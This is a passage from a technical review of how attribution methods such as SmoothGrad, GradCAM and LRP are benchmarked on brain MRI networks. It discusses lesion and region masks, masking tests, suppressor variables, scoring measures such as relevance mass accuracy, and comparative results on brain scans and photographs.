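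### White matter lesions and their masks

Lesions already differ in this way from person to person. Siegel and colleagues trained a network to predict white matter lesion volume from FLAIR scans of more than 44,000 participants. Each person's mask consists of their own lesions. The network reached an $R^2$ of 0.93. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the target that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

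UK Biobank has too many scans for people to outline the lesions by hand, so it uses a program called BIANCA. Griffanti, Zamboni and colleagues (2016) describe the method in *BIANCA (Brain Intensity AbNormality Classification Algorithm)*. The program represents each voxel by its brightness and position and finds the 40 most similar voxels in a hand-labelled set. If enough of those 40 are lesion voxels, it labels the new voxel as lesion too.

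Griffanti and colleagues compared BIANCA's masks with hand-drawn ones, using an overlap score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.76 in older people, including patients with Alzheimer's disease, and about 0.52 in people who had recently had a minor stroke or a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. They attribute the lower score mainly to the thick slices in those scans. Overlap was higher in people with many lesions. Total lesion volumes agreed much more closely than lesion positions, with a score of 0.99 out of 1 in the first group. *The orbitofrontal cortex functionally links obesity and white matter hyperintensities*, a study that used UK Biobank's masks, mentions that BIANCA sometimes misses small, deep lesions. Its researchers corrected the masks by hand.

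Such mistakes matter less for this benchmark than they would in a clinic, because the target is the volume of the voxels that BIANCA marked. A lesion that BIANCA misses is therefore absent from both the target and the mask. But the network can't reproduce every mistake. If a missed lesion looks like any other, the network will probably still include it in the predicted volume, and a map that correctly shows this will have relevance outside the mask.

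There is also a mismatch between the target Siegel and colleagues describe, overall lesion load, and the UK Biobank data field they name, which records only periventricular lesions. According to Smith and colleagues, these are lesion voxels within ten millimetres of a ventricle, and those farther away are deep lesions. UK Biobank reports that participants had an average of 5,874 cubic millimetres of lesions at their first brain scan, of which it classifies 1,254, or 21%, as deep.

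Siegel and colleagues do not mention removing the deep lesions from the masks. If the masks still contain them, a map gets credit for marking tissue that doesn't count towards the target, which makes the test a little too easy. The ventricles are also useful to the network, because whether a lesion counts depends on its distance from the nearest ventricle. If the network uses them, relevance along the ventricle walls would be faithful, although most of it would lie outside the mask.

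Unlike the other targets, lesion volume is uncorrected. It correlated with age (r = 0.66) in the stroke group that Griffanti and colleagues studied, so the network could use any visible sign of ageing as a proxy. Age alone predicts lesion volume far too weakly to produce an $R^2$ of 0.93, so the network almost certainly detects the lesions themselves, though it may also use other signs of ageing to refine its estimate. Relevance outside the lesions is therefore weaker evidence of a faulty map than it would be if the target were local by construction.

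### Blanking out the target region

To check that the corrected IDPs are local, Siegel and colleagues set every voxel in the target region to zero, trained a new network on the altered scans and tested it on scans with the same alteration. Retraining is essential because a network trained on complete scans might fail on the altered ones only because its training included no such scans. The retrained network can learn to use proxy features elsewhere in the scan, so if it still can't predict the target, the rest of the scan probably contains little information about it.

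The table shows how well the networks predicted each measurement and how many of the significantly correlated voxels lay in the region's mask before and after the correction.

| Measurement | $R^2$, raw | $R^2$, corrected | $R^2$, corrected, region blanked out | Correlated voxels in mask, raw | Correlated voxels in mask, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 15% | 100% |
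| Putamen, brightness | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 16% | 97% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 11% | 90% |
| Caudate, volume | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 14% | 99% |
| Lateral ventricle, volume | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 42% | 97% |
| Brain stem, volume | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 10% | 45% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 8% | 60% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 7% | 52% |
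| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 6% | 97% |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 13% | 96% |

For most targets, the collapse is complete. The percentages on the right are less independent evidence, because Siegel and colleagues chose the number of components by looking at the same kind of correlation. They did not use the masking results for that choice, so the masking test is the better check.

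The result for the left hippocampus is reassuring because the correction did not remove the right hippocampus as a possible proxy feature. The network reached only 0.04 even though, assuming the hole covered only the left side, its input still included the whole right hippocampus.

The brain stem is the clear exception, because the network still reached an $R^2$ of 0.31 with that region blanked out, or 40% of its performance on complete scans. Siegel and colleagues explain this by the brain stem's extensive connections and its large, well-defined shape. They also mention some remaining signal for the ventricles, although their table gives 0.00. A network that predicts the corrected volume of the brain stem can use proxy features elsewhere in the brain, so relevance there is not clear evidence of an error.

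The two measurements of cortical thickness are harder to interpret. After the correction, 40% and 48% of the correlated voxels still lay outside the mask, yet the networks could not predict anything without the target region. Both results can be true because a network could easily miss very weak signals. With 5,000 people, a correlation of about 0.07 is significant even after a strict correction for testing hundreds of thousands of voxels, but a voxel with that correlation explains only half a percent of the variation in the target. The task was also hard to begin with, which makes failure less surprising. Even with the complete scan, the network explained only 27% of the variation in the thickness of the short insular gyrus. For these two targets, the masking test is therefore weaker evidence that the rest of the brain contains no signal.

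The networks in the masking test also had 18 layers, whereas those that produced the main attribution maps had 50. A deeper network might learn a proxy feature that a shallower one does not, but a large difference is unlikely because $R^2$ was exactly zero for so many targets.

### How large was the hole?

Siegel and colleagues enlarged the target region on all sides before blanking it out, but they give the margin as 20 millimetres in the methods section of the manuscript on corrected IDPs and as 2 millimetres in the appendix. It is therefore uncertain how much of the brain was missing from the networks' input.

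The difference is large for a small structure. If the hippocampus were a rod with rounded ends, 40 millimetres long and 10 millimetres thick, its volume would be about 3 cubic centimetres. A 2-millimetre margin would increase this to about 6 cubic centimetres, and a 20-millimetre margin to about 124. Some of the larger volume would fall outside the brain, but the hole would still include much of the temporal lobe on that side and part of the adjacent ventricle.

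The test would show that almost all the signal comes from the hippocampus and its immediate border if the margin was small, but only that it comes from somewhere within 2 centimetres if the margin was large. The mask for scoring the maps extends only 2 millimetres beyond the region. If the hole extended further, relevance between the edge of the mask and the edge of the hole might be based on real signal and still count as misplaced.

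There is some reason to think the larger figure is correct. For one of their scores, Siegel and colleagues ignore relevance within two centimetres of the target region because they had found effectively no information about the target beyond that distance. If they had found this with a 2-millimetre margin, they could have justified ignoring a much smaller area around the target.

### A network that passes the test and still uses the whole brain

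Even with an exact margin, the masking test shows only that a network can't predict the target without the region. The network may also need other parts of the brain.

A variant of the head-size example makes this precise. Let hippocampal volume be

$$V=L+G$$

where $L$ is a local part, specific to the hippocampus, and $G$ is a global part that the hippocampus shares with the rest of the brain. Assume that $L$ and $G$ are independent and have the same variance. A perfect correction removes $G$, so the target is $L$.

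As in the earlier example, $V$ alone gives an $R^2$ of 0.5, while a network that can also measure $G$ elsewhere in the brain can compute $V-G=L$ and predict the target perfectly. With the hippocampus blanked out, the network can measure only $G$, which does not predict the target by itself.

| What the network sees | What it can measure | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| The whole brain | $V$ and $G$ | 1 |
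| Everything except the hippocampus | $G$ | 0 |
| Only the hippocampus | $V$ | 0.5 |

The masking test compares the first two rows. Half of the full performance depends on tissue outside the hippocampus, even though the drop from 1 to 0 seems to show that all of it depends on the hippocampus alone. The suppressor variable here is $G$ instead of head size.

The effect also occurs when the variances are unequal. If the global part makes up a share $g$ of the variance of the raw measurement, the region alone gives an $R^2$ of $1-g$, and the rest of the brain supplies the other $g$. The more variance a correction removes, the more a perfect network can improve its prediction by using the rest of the brain. Outside information may therefore be most useful for targets like cortical area, which needed up to 425 components.

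In the real scans, the main suppressor may be general shrinkage with age. It is probably not head size, because registration has already brought all the brains to about the same size. A hippocampus of a given size might be normal for a brain that has shrunk all over but small for one that has not, so a network needs information about overall shrinkage. The ventricles are one of the easiest places to see this shrinkage, so a map for corrected hippocampal volume that marks them could be faithful.

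How visible this would be on a map depends on where the network gets its information. If it estimates $G$ as the average of $n$ measurements spread over the brain, it computes

$$\hat L=V-\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}G_k$$

The gradient is 1 for the hippocampal measurement and $-1/n$ for each of the others. With 100 other measurements, each gets a hundredth of the relevance of the hippocampus, even though together they matter just as much. The map would show a bright hippocampus and a faint signal in the other regions that most readers would ignore. If the network used only the ventricles in place of these other measurements, they would be about as prominent as the hippocampus.

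How much real networks do this is an open question. Clark and colleagues point out that a network must use suppressors to be optimal, but a trained network need not be optimal. They had expected suppression to raise the scores in their watermark experiment, but the highest scores came from networks trained without watermarks. The hippocampus itself may also contain some information about $G$, for example in the contrast of its tissue or the fluid around it. The network would then need the rest of the brain less than the model suggests.

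### Errors or useful context

Siegel and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the masking test. They write that, with corrected IDPs, performance "depends solely on the target anatomical region", and that any relevance outside it can confidently be called a failure of the attribution method. In the manuscript on corrected IDPs, they call such a failure unambiguous. They argue that relevance outside the region must come from either a proxy feature or the method, and that the correction has ruled out proxy features.

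According to the supplement to the same preprint, a network can in principle predict a raw IDP from the target region alone, because the region determines the measurement completely. To predict a corrected IDP, the network has to relate the region to the global effects that the correction removed. Siegel and colleagues accept that this is "a plausible source for relevance attributions" outside the mask. The correction therefore rules out most of the proxy features that raw IDPs allow, but it introduces another ambiguity by making context outside the region useful.

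They reply that this makes corrected IDPs more realistic, since doctors also have to judge a structure's size against the general shrinkage that comes with age. This is true, but it makes the ground truth less certain. They also argue that suppressors are a "rather technical insight of model behavior", and that in biomedicine a method should prioritize regions with a direct and meaningful relationship to the target.

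That standard is defensible, and it is close to the statistical association property that Haufe, a co-author of the preprint, and colleagues propose. But it differs from faithfulness. A method that correctly marks the ventricles because the network uses them would fail this benchmark, while a method that overlooks suppressors would do well. The difference matters for the multiple sclerosis maps, where the question was how the network had treated the ventricles.

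This does not mean that relevance outside the mask is usually faithful. If a map marks a random patch of cortex, the possibility that some network might have used it as a suppressor is not enough reason to accept the map. The patch would have to carry information about the global effects that the correction removed, and the network would have to have learned to use it. The masking test can't establish whether either condition holds, because a suppressor doesn't improve the prediction once the target region is removed.

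### Keeping only the target region

The converse test would fill much of this gap. A researcher would blank out everything except the hippocampus, train a new network on what is left and compare its $R^2$ with the 0.72 that a network reached on complete scans. This test corresponds to the row with an $R^2$ of 0.5 in the model above.

If the new network also reached about 0.72, the rest of the brain would add nothing useful, and it would be much harder to argue that relevance outside the region reflects useful context. If it reached only 0.4, the remaining 0.32 would be the gain from the rest of the brain. Running the test for all ten targets would show which of them have a nearly complete ground truth. Siegel and colleagues report no such test. The University of Tübingen's benchmarking project, which is to develop such targets further, would be a natural place to run it.

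The margin would need to be chosen carefully here too. With 20 millimetres of surrounding tissue, the network would see part of a ventricle along with the hippocampus and could use it to estimate general shrinkage. The test would then underestimate the contribution of tissue outside the hippocampus. With 2 millimetres, the network might not see the edge of the hippocampus in people whose anatomy differs from the template, and the test would overestimate that contribution. Running the test with several margins would show how much the margin affects the result.

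Even a clear result would describe a newly trained network. The network that produced the maps might still rely on the ventricles, even if it could have done just as well without them. A researcher could test this by altering that network's input without retraining it, for example by keeping each person's hippocampus and replacing the rest of the scan with someone else's. If the prediction hardly changes, the network isn't using the rest of the brain, and a map that marks the ventricles is wrong. A change would be harder to interpret, because the seam between the two scans might have caused it.

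## Scoring an attribution map against a known region

Researchers who agree on the mask must still choose how to score a map against it. The mask marks each voxel as inside or outside the region, whereas the map gives each of the seven million voxels a number. Researchers use several measures, which can rank the same maps differently.

### Measures that compare voxels

Let $R_i$ be the relevance at voxel $i$, with no negative values, and let $M$ be the mask. Relevance mass accuracy (RMA) is the share of the total relevance that falls inside the mask:

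$$\mathrm{RMA}=\frac{\sum_{i\in M}R_i}{\sum_i R_i}$$

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* introduced RMA together with relevance rank accuracy, which uses only the order of the values. If the mask has $K$ voxels, rank accuracy is the share of the map's $K$ most relevant voxels, $T_K$, that lie inside it:

$$\text{rank accuracy}=\frac{|T_K\cap M|}{K}$$

In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest-valued voxel lies inside the mask ($\arg\max_i R_i\in M$), and a method's score is its share of hits. Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call this "extremely loose". On photographs, always pointing at the centre of the image already does well. On registered brain scans, a method could do even better by pointing at the same coordinate in every scan.

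Intersection over union (IoU) compares the mask with the set $T$ of all voxels above some threshold:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|T\cap M|}{|T\cup M|}$$

The overlap score is 1 only if the map and the region coincide exactly, so a map scores lower for leaving out part of the region, even if the network never used that part. Relevance mass accuracy (RMA) and rank accuracy were intended to penalize such omissions less.

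None of these measures account for how far misplaced relevance is from the mask. *XAI-TRIS* therefore also uses the earth mover's distance, which is the least effort needed to shift a map's relevance until it covers the mask evenly. It divides this value by the longest distance in the image and subtracts the result from 1, so a map that misses by a few pixels scores higher than one that misses by half the image.

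*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (Asare, 2026) shows how much the choice of score matters. It evaluated maps for six networks that classify brain tumours on two-dimensional MRI, using 165 test images in which experts had outlined the tumour. GradCAM++ on one vision transformer put 10% of its relevance inside the tumour, the highest share of any combination of method and network, but its IoU was only 0.019. GradCAM on a convolutional network put 8.5% inside the tumour and had an IoU of 0.076.

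An IoU of 0.076 is also low, but it is close to the maximum this comparison allows. The tumours fill 1.6% of the image on average, and Asare compares them with the top 20% of each map. If that 20% contained the whole tumour, the IoU would be about $0.016/0.2=0.08$.

### Two invented maps, step by step

Siegel and colleagues use RMA as their main measure, but they process each map before scoring it. They take absolute values, smooth the map with a filter 4 millimetres wide, divide it by its 99th percentile, and set everything below that percentile to zero. For corrected IDPs and artificial diseases, they also widen the mask by 2 millimetres, because voxels at the border contain information about a region's shape and volume.

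A row of 25 voxels, each 2 millimetres wide, is enough to follow these steps. The target region is voxels 12 to 14. Two invented maps both give 8 to each of these voxels and 4 to the neighbours on either side, voxels 11 and 15. They differ only in the rest of the row:

- The diffuse map gives −1 to each of the other 20 voxels.
- The concentrated map gives −5 to each of voxels 20 to 23, which could be a ventricle, and 0 elsewhere.

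Both maps could be faithful. A network may need to subtract global effects, as in the earlier model of a corrected hippocampal volume, and it can estimate those effects from the whole brain or from one conspicuous structure.

With the signs left in, the region has 24 units of relevance and the whole row has $24+8-20=12$, so RMA would be 2, but a share can't exceed 1. Taking absolute values raises the total to 52, and RMA is $24/52=0.46$ for both maps.

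Smoothing replaces each voxel's value with half that value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, which approximates a 4-millimetre filter. The three target voxels now have the values 7, 8 and 7, and RMA falls to $22/52=0.42$. Rescaling divides every value by the same number, so it changes the colours in a figure but not RMA.

The row is too short for a cut at the 99th percentile, so the example uses the 80th, which keeps the five highest values. In the diffuse map, these values are in voxels 11 to 15 and total 30.5. In the concentrated map, they are in the three target voxels and two ventricle voxels and total 32. Widening the mask by 2 millimetres adds voxels 11 and 15.

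| RMA after each step | Diffuse map | Concentrated map |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Smoothing | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Rescaling | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Cut at the 80th percentile | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Wider mask | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Measured against the wider mask, the finished maps have rank accuracies of 1.00 and 0.60 and IoUs of 1.00 and 0.43. Both maps score a hit in the pointing game. Without the cut, their RMAs against the wider mask would have been 0.59 and 0.58, so nearly all of the final difference between the maps comes from the cut.

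### What the cut removes

The effect is at least as strong at full size. A whole scan has 7.2 million voxels, so a cut at the 99th percentile keeps about 72,000, or 72 cubic centimetres. This assumes that the percentile is calculated over the whole scan, including the empty space around the brain. That seems likely, since Siegel and colleagues used lower cuts for photographs because photographs have less background.

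Suppose that half of a map's relevance lies in a hippocampal mask of 6 cubic centimetres and the other half is spread almost evenly over the rest of a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres. The cut keeps the whole mask but only 66 of the other 1,494 cubic centimetres. RMA rises from 0.50 to

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\times 66/1494}\approx 0.96$$

If a network used the whole brain for context, its map would show this kind of faint, widespread relevance. A high RMA after the cut is therefore little evidence about whether the network needed the rest of the brain. The cut also means that if two networks depend equally on outside tissue, but one uses a single ventricle and the other uses the whole brain, the first gets a lower score for an equally faithful map.

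Siegel and colleagues apply the cut because raw maps are noisy and hard to read. They compared maps with no cut to maps cut at the 80th, 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles, and chose the 99th because it gave the highest scores in nearly all cases. As a check, they rescored every method with the best cut for each task and found almost the same scores and the same ranking. But the 99th percentile was usually the best cut, so this agreement was nearly guaranteed. Scores without any cut would be a better check, especially for maps with a lot of faint relevance.

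Researchers commonly choose how to process attribution maps by comparing the resulting scores. Colour photographs have three values per pixel, and the CLEVR-XAI benchmark tried ten ways of combining them and reported the best one for each method and measure. It also left out pictures for which GradCAM's map was zero everywhere, which would make RMA zero divided by zero, although an empty map is surely a failure for someone who wants an explanation. Such scores describe a method at its best, but a researcher with a map of a real disease has no ground truth for choosing the settings.

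### Losing the sign

Siegel and colleagues take absolute values because their masks mark where the signal is, not whether it raises or lowers the prediction. This is reasonable, but a map with every sign reversed would get the same score. In both invented maps, all the relevance far from the region is negative, which hints that the network is subtracting something. Taking absolute values makes this relevance look the same as positive relevance in the wrong place.

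For photographs, they dropped negative values instead, because the masks there outline the object the network is supposed to recognise. On the invented row, this rule would remove everything beyond voxels 11 and 15, and both maps would have an RMA of 1 against the wider mask without any smoothing or cut. With absolute values, the RMA is 0.62. RMA therefore doesn't measure quite the same thing for brain scans as it does for photographs.

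The order of the steps also matters. If noise alternates between 1 and −1 from voxel to voxel, smoothing cancels it, but taking absolute values first turns it into a constant background of 1, which smoothing doesn't remove. This may be one reason a high cut raised the scores so consistently.

Tjoa and Guan keep the sign of the relevance values. They drew artificial cells in ten classes and divided relevance into five bands: strong positive, weak positive, near zero, weak negative and strong negative. Their ground truth contains no negative values, so a method gets no credit for pixels where it produces them. A brain benchmark could do the same, or report positive and negative relevance separately inside and outside the mask.

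### Hits and false positives by region

RMA doesn't show whether a reader would pick out the right structure, so Siegel and colleagues add two measures that treat each map as a success or a failure. For the hit rate, they score every atlas region by the 99th percentile of the relevance inside it and rank the regions. They use the 99th percentile because an average would underrate a large region with a small bright spot, and a maximum would overrate a small region with one stray voxel. A map counts as a hit if the true region ranks in the top three, rather than only first, because small neighbours, such as the groove beside a target fold, sometimes rank very high and may help to locate the border.

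In their brain-age analysis, they merge left and right regions by keeping the higher-ranked side, which leaves 101 regions. If the hit rate uses the same list, a random ranking would produce a hit about 3% of the time. But then a map that marked the right hippocampus would also count as a hit for the left one.

The false positive rate concerns relevance far from the target. Let $M_{20}$ be the mask widened by 20 millimetres. A map counts as a false positive if any voxel outside this area has more relevance than the 99th percentile inside it:

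$$\max_{i\notin M_{20}}R_i\;>\;Q_{99}\{R_i: i\in M_{20}\}$$

This criterion is strict in that a single voxel above the threshold, anywhere in the brain, can make a map a false positive, but lenient in that it ignores voxels within 2 centimetres of the region. In the invented row, 2 centimetres is ten voxels, so the widened mask covers everything except the two end voxels. The ventricle in the concentrated map begins only 12 millimetres from the region and is never counted. The diffuse map isn't a false positive either, because its end voxels are far below the threshold, even though more than a third of its original relevance lies outside the region and its immediate neighbours.

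A map can be both a hit and a false positive if the right region ranks second and a distant structure ranks first. The same map can therefore count toward both the "true positive rate" and the "false positive rate", despite their names.

### Small regions score lower

A map that spread its relevance at random would have an expected RMA equal to the mask's share of the volume:

$$\mathrm{RMA}_{\text{chance}}=\frac{|M|}{N}$$

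where $N$ is the number of voxels that can receive relevance. For a mask of 6 cubic centimetres in a brain of 1,500, this is 0.4%. For a mask four times as large, it is 1.6%. An RMA of 0.2 is thus 50 times chance for the smaller region but only 12.5 times chance for the larger one.

Asare reports this ratio for every network and method. The GradCAM family scored between 0.25 and 6.2 times chance, so some maps placed less relevance in the tumour than random relevance would. In the best case, 10% of the relevance fell inside the tumour, about six times what random relevance would give. But most of the relevance still lay outside the tumour, and the highest hit rate in the pointing game was 25.5%.

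Dividing by chance doesn't make regions fully comparable, because the largest possible ratio is $N/|M|$. This is 250 for the smaller mask and about 62 for the larger one, so the ratio favours small regions, whereas RMA favours large ones. The simplest solution is to report both RMA and the ratio. Comparing methods on the same scans and the same target avoids the problem, because the chance level is the same for each method. The problem remains when scores are averaged over different targets, or over people with different amounts of white matter damage.

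Smoothing also lowers RMA more for small regions. If a perfect map spreads all its relevance evenly inside a cube-shaped lesion, a 4-millimetre Gaussian filter moves some of that relevance across the border. Before the cut, RMA falls from 1 to about 0.65 for a lesion 10 millimetres on a side, and to about 0.39 for one 5 millimetres on a side.

Widening the mask compensates for most of this. With 2 extra millimetres on every side, the score for the 10-millimetre cube would return to about 0.94. But Siegel and colleagues don't widen lesion masks, because they argue that lesions stand out by their brightness and not by a well-defined border. The highest score a method can realistically reach is therefore lower for lesions than for anatomical regions, and lowest for people whose lesions are small and scattered. A low RMA on the lesion task doesn't by itself mean that the maps are worse there.

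### A perfect score for half an explanation

RMA measures precision, the share of a map's relevance that falls inside the known region, but not completeness, the share of the region that the map marks. *XAI-TRIS* adopted it for this reason. A network may solve a task with only some of the informative pixels, and a map that marks only those pixels is correct.

The argument fails for the first artificial disease because the network must have used both the caudate and the gyrus rectus. A map that marks only the caudate has an RMA of 1, whereas a map with 45% of its relevance in each region and 10% elsewhere has an RMA of 0.9.

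Reporting each region's share separately would show the difference with no extra work. There is no correct ratio between the shares, but each should at least be clearly above its region's chance level.

Another option is to report completeness next to precision, as Tjoa and Guan do. With $T$ again the set of voxels above a threshold,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|T\cap M|}{|T|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|T\cap M|}{|M|}$$

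The map that marks only the caudate has a precision of 1, and if the two regions are the same size, its recall is at most 0.5. But a gradient map of a hippocampus may faithfully show only a thin shell at the border, and its recall would then be low even though nothing is missing. Low recall within one region is therefore weak evidence of an error, while missing an entire region is stronger evidence.

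### What a coloured table hides

Siegel and colleagues summarise their results in coloured tables with a row for each task and a column for each method. To bring out differences between methods, they rescale every row so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1:

$$s'=\frac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}$$

Suppose three methods have RMA scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 on one task and 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02 on another. After rescaling, both rows become 1, 0.5 and 0 and get identical colours, although all three methods did well on the first task and badly on the second. The darkest cell in each row marks the method with the highest score on that task, even if that score is low.

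The colours also depend on which other methods are in the table. If a fourth method scored 0.20 on the first task, the scaled score of the method with 0.80 would rise from 0 to 0.86, even though its maps had not changed. The unscaled scores, which Siegel and colleagues provide in supplementary tables, are the ones to use for judging how good a method is.

### Controls that need no network

A random map, given the same smoothing, cut and mask as the attribution maps, provides the score expected by chance. *XAI-TRIS* includes one, along with the image itself and two edge filters, and treats all four as baselines that attribution methods should outperform. Siegel and colleagues include no such baseline among the methods they test.

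In brain scans, an edge filter would be most informative as a comparison for the ventricles and the brain stem, where fluid and tissue meet at sharp borders. Because it marks every strong edge, it might score fairly well there without any information about the network. It should do badly on the putamen, whose borders are faint. If an attribution method also scores high on the ventricles and low on the putamen, its scores may come from contrast in the scan.

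Because registration puts the left hippocampus in nearly the same place in every scan, a method could score well by producing one fixed map for all participants. Comparisons with random maps and edge filters can't detect this problem. Only the lesion task, where each person has a different mask, tests whether the maps fit the individual.

The ten corrected IDPs allow one more control. All ten networks take the same kind of scan, so a researcher can score the maps for hippocampal volume against the caudate mask, and vice versa. If the maps for one target score no higher on its region than the maps for the other nine targets do, the method is marking something that all ten networks or scans have in common. The CLEVR-XAI benchmark includes a similar control. It pairs each picture with several questions, and each simple question concerns a single object, so a method that highlights every object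 scores poorly.

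## What the largest 3D comparison found and how to explain it

Of the methods Siegel and colleagues tested, SmoothGrad gave the most reliable maps. GradCAM often missed the target region, and LRP often marked distant parts of the brain as well as the target. These two methods are among those brain researchers have used most, so the failures could affect many published maps. Input × Gradient and DeepLift also did well, which helps to explain why LRP failed.

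### Hits and false positives in eight regions

The detailed results cover eight of the ten corrected IDPs, excluding the brain stem and the lateral ventricle. Leaving these two out makes LRP look slightly worse, because LRP did unusually well on large structures with sharp borders, such as the ventricles, although it produced artefacts there too.

The first table gives the hit rates, which are the share of people for whom the true region ranked in the top three. It includes GradCAM at four depths, from the last convolutional layer back to the first block, where the grid is finest.

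| Measurement | SmoothGrad | GradCAM, last layer | GradCAM, third block | GradCAM, second block | GradCAM, first block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Putamen, brightness | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Caudate, volume | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
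| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

A random ranking would score about 0.03, so GradCAM from the first block is no better than guessing. GradCAM from the last layer found the caudate in 84% of people but almost never found the putamen. With more than 4,500 people in the test set, the putamen's rate of 0.00 is worse than chance, so the maps must have repeatedly pointed to the same wrong places. Moving back one block raised the hit rate for the hippocampus from 0.06 to 0.65 but lowered it for the caudate from 0.84 to 0.08.

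LRP fails in a different way. The next table gives the false positive rate for each of the four sets of LRP rules, which is the share of maps with strong relevance more than two centimetres from the target region.

| Measurement | SmoothGrad | Alpha2-beta1 | Alpha2-beta1 with flat first layer | Z-plus | Z-plus with flat first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
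| Putamen, brightness | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Caudate, volume | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

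LRP did worst on the two thickness measurements. Some of the distant relevance may reflect real signal, because for these two targets many correlated voxels still lay outside the mask after the correction. SmoothGrad's highest rate, 0.22, was also for one of these targets. But SmoothGrad was applied to the same networks, and for the short insular gyrus it produced a false positive in only 4% of people, compared with at least 86% for LRP.

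Averaged over all tasks, SmoothGrad had a higher RMA than every version of LRP and GradCAM, with p-values below 0.00001. The p-values are this small mostly because the test set includes thousands of people, and they give little information about how the scores would change with another training run or other brain regions. SmoothGrad also had a lower false positive rate than all four versions of LRP in all eight regions, which is more convincing evidence than the p-values.

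Siegel and colleagues also rate Input × Gradient and DeepLift as reliable, but they recommend SmoothGrad over these two because it needs no baseline. The benchmark therefore divides the methods the same way the multiple sclerosis maps did, and the methods that did well on it are those that gave patients' ventricles less relevance. This is indirect evidence that the network had learned to discount enlarged ventricles. It is only indirect because age has no single region that a map should mark.

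### Diseases, lesions and a second network

The networks diagnosed the two artificial diseases with accuracies of 83% and 80%, compared with 75% for labeling everyone healthy. SmoothGrad again assigned much of its relevance to the right regions, even though the signal came from two separate places and the networks made a fair number of mistakes.

It also located white matter lesions better than the other methods, even though lesions vary in position from person to person. But individual maps were less sharp for lesions than for anatomical regions. The published group image is easier to read than a typical individual map because it averages the maps of people with the top 1% of lesion volumes, and because Siegel and colleagues multiplied the relevance by four to make it visible.

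They repeated the main analyses with DenseNet-121, a network in which each layer receives the outputs of all the earlier layers in its block. With the same training settings, they found about the same predictive accuracy and the same pattern among the attribution methods, so a quirk of ResNet-50 probably didn't cause the results. But both are convolutional networks with shortcuts between their layers, so this doesn't show whether the results would hold for a very different design.

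### The reversal on photographs

Siegel and colleagues think that LRP and GradCAM failed because researchers had tuned them to photographs. To test this, they ran the same methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using a pretrained 2D ResNet-50. They used the outline of the labelled object, widened by three pixels, as the ground truth. They excluded images in which the object filled more than half the frame, which left 7,769 outlines.

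The ranking reversed. LRP and GradCAM had high RMA scores on photographs, and SmoothGrad's were comparatively low. But the two benchmarks differ in much more than the kind of image:

| | Brain scans | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Task | mostly predicting a number | choosing a class |
| Ground truth | region that defines the target | outline of the object |
| Negative relevance | made positive | discarded |
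| Cut | 99th percentile | 95th percentile |
| Smoothing | 4 millimetres | none mentioned |
| DeepLift's baseline | mean scan | zeros |

Discarding negative relevance puts SmoothGrad at a disadvantage on photographs. Suppose a network recognises a black cat by its dark fur. Brightening the fur would lower the score for "cat", so the gradient there is negative, and discarding negative values removes the cat from the map. Input × Gradient would keep it, because a black pixel also has a negative value after normalisation, so the product is positive. Siegel and colleagues also summed the three colour channels before discarding negative values, so a positive gradient for red could cancel a negative one for blue. Without smoothing, the speckle typical of gradients would lower SmoothGrad's score further.

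These differences probably don't account for the whole reversal. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) also used a ResNet-50 and outlines from the same collection, but took absolute values for every method. GradCAM put 58% of its relevance inside the object and SmoothGrad 46%, while a random map would put 18% there. GradCAM's lead on photographs therefore doesn't depend on discarding negative values. The lead is modest, though, and VarGrad, which uses the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average, matched GradCAM's score.

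The best evidence for LRP comes from a test that doesn't use object outlines, so they can't have influenced the result. Binder, Weber and colleagues (*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, 2022) replaced patches of photographs with blurred copies and measured how well each map matched the resulting changes in the network's output. Several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients. The patches were 15 pixels wide, which may favour smooth maps over speckled ones.

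The difference between predicting a number and choosing a class is not enough to explain the reversal either, because the artificial diseases are also a classification task and SmoothGrad still did well on them.

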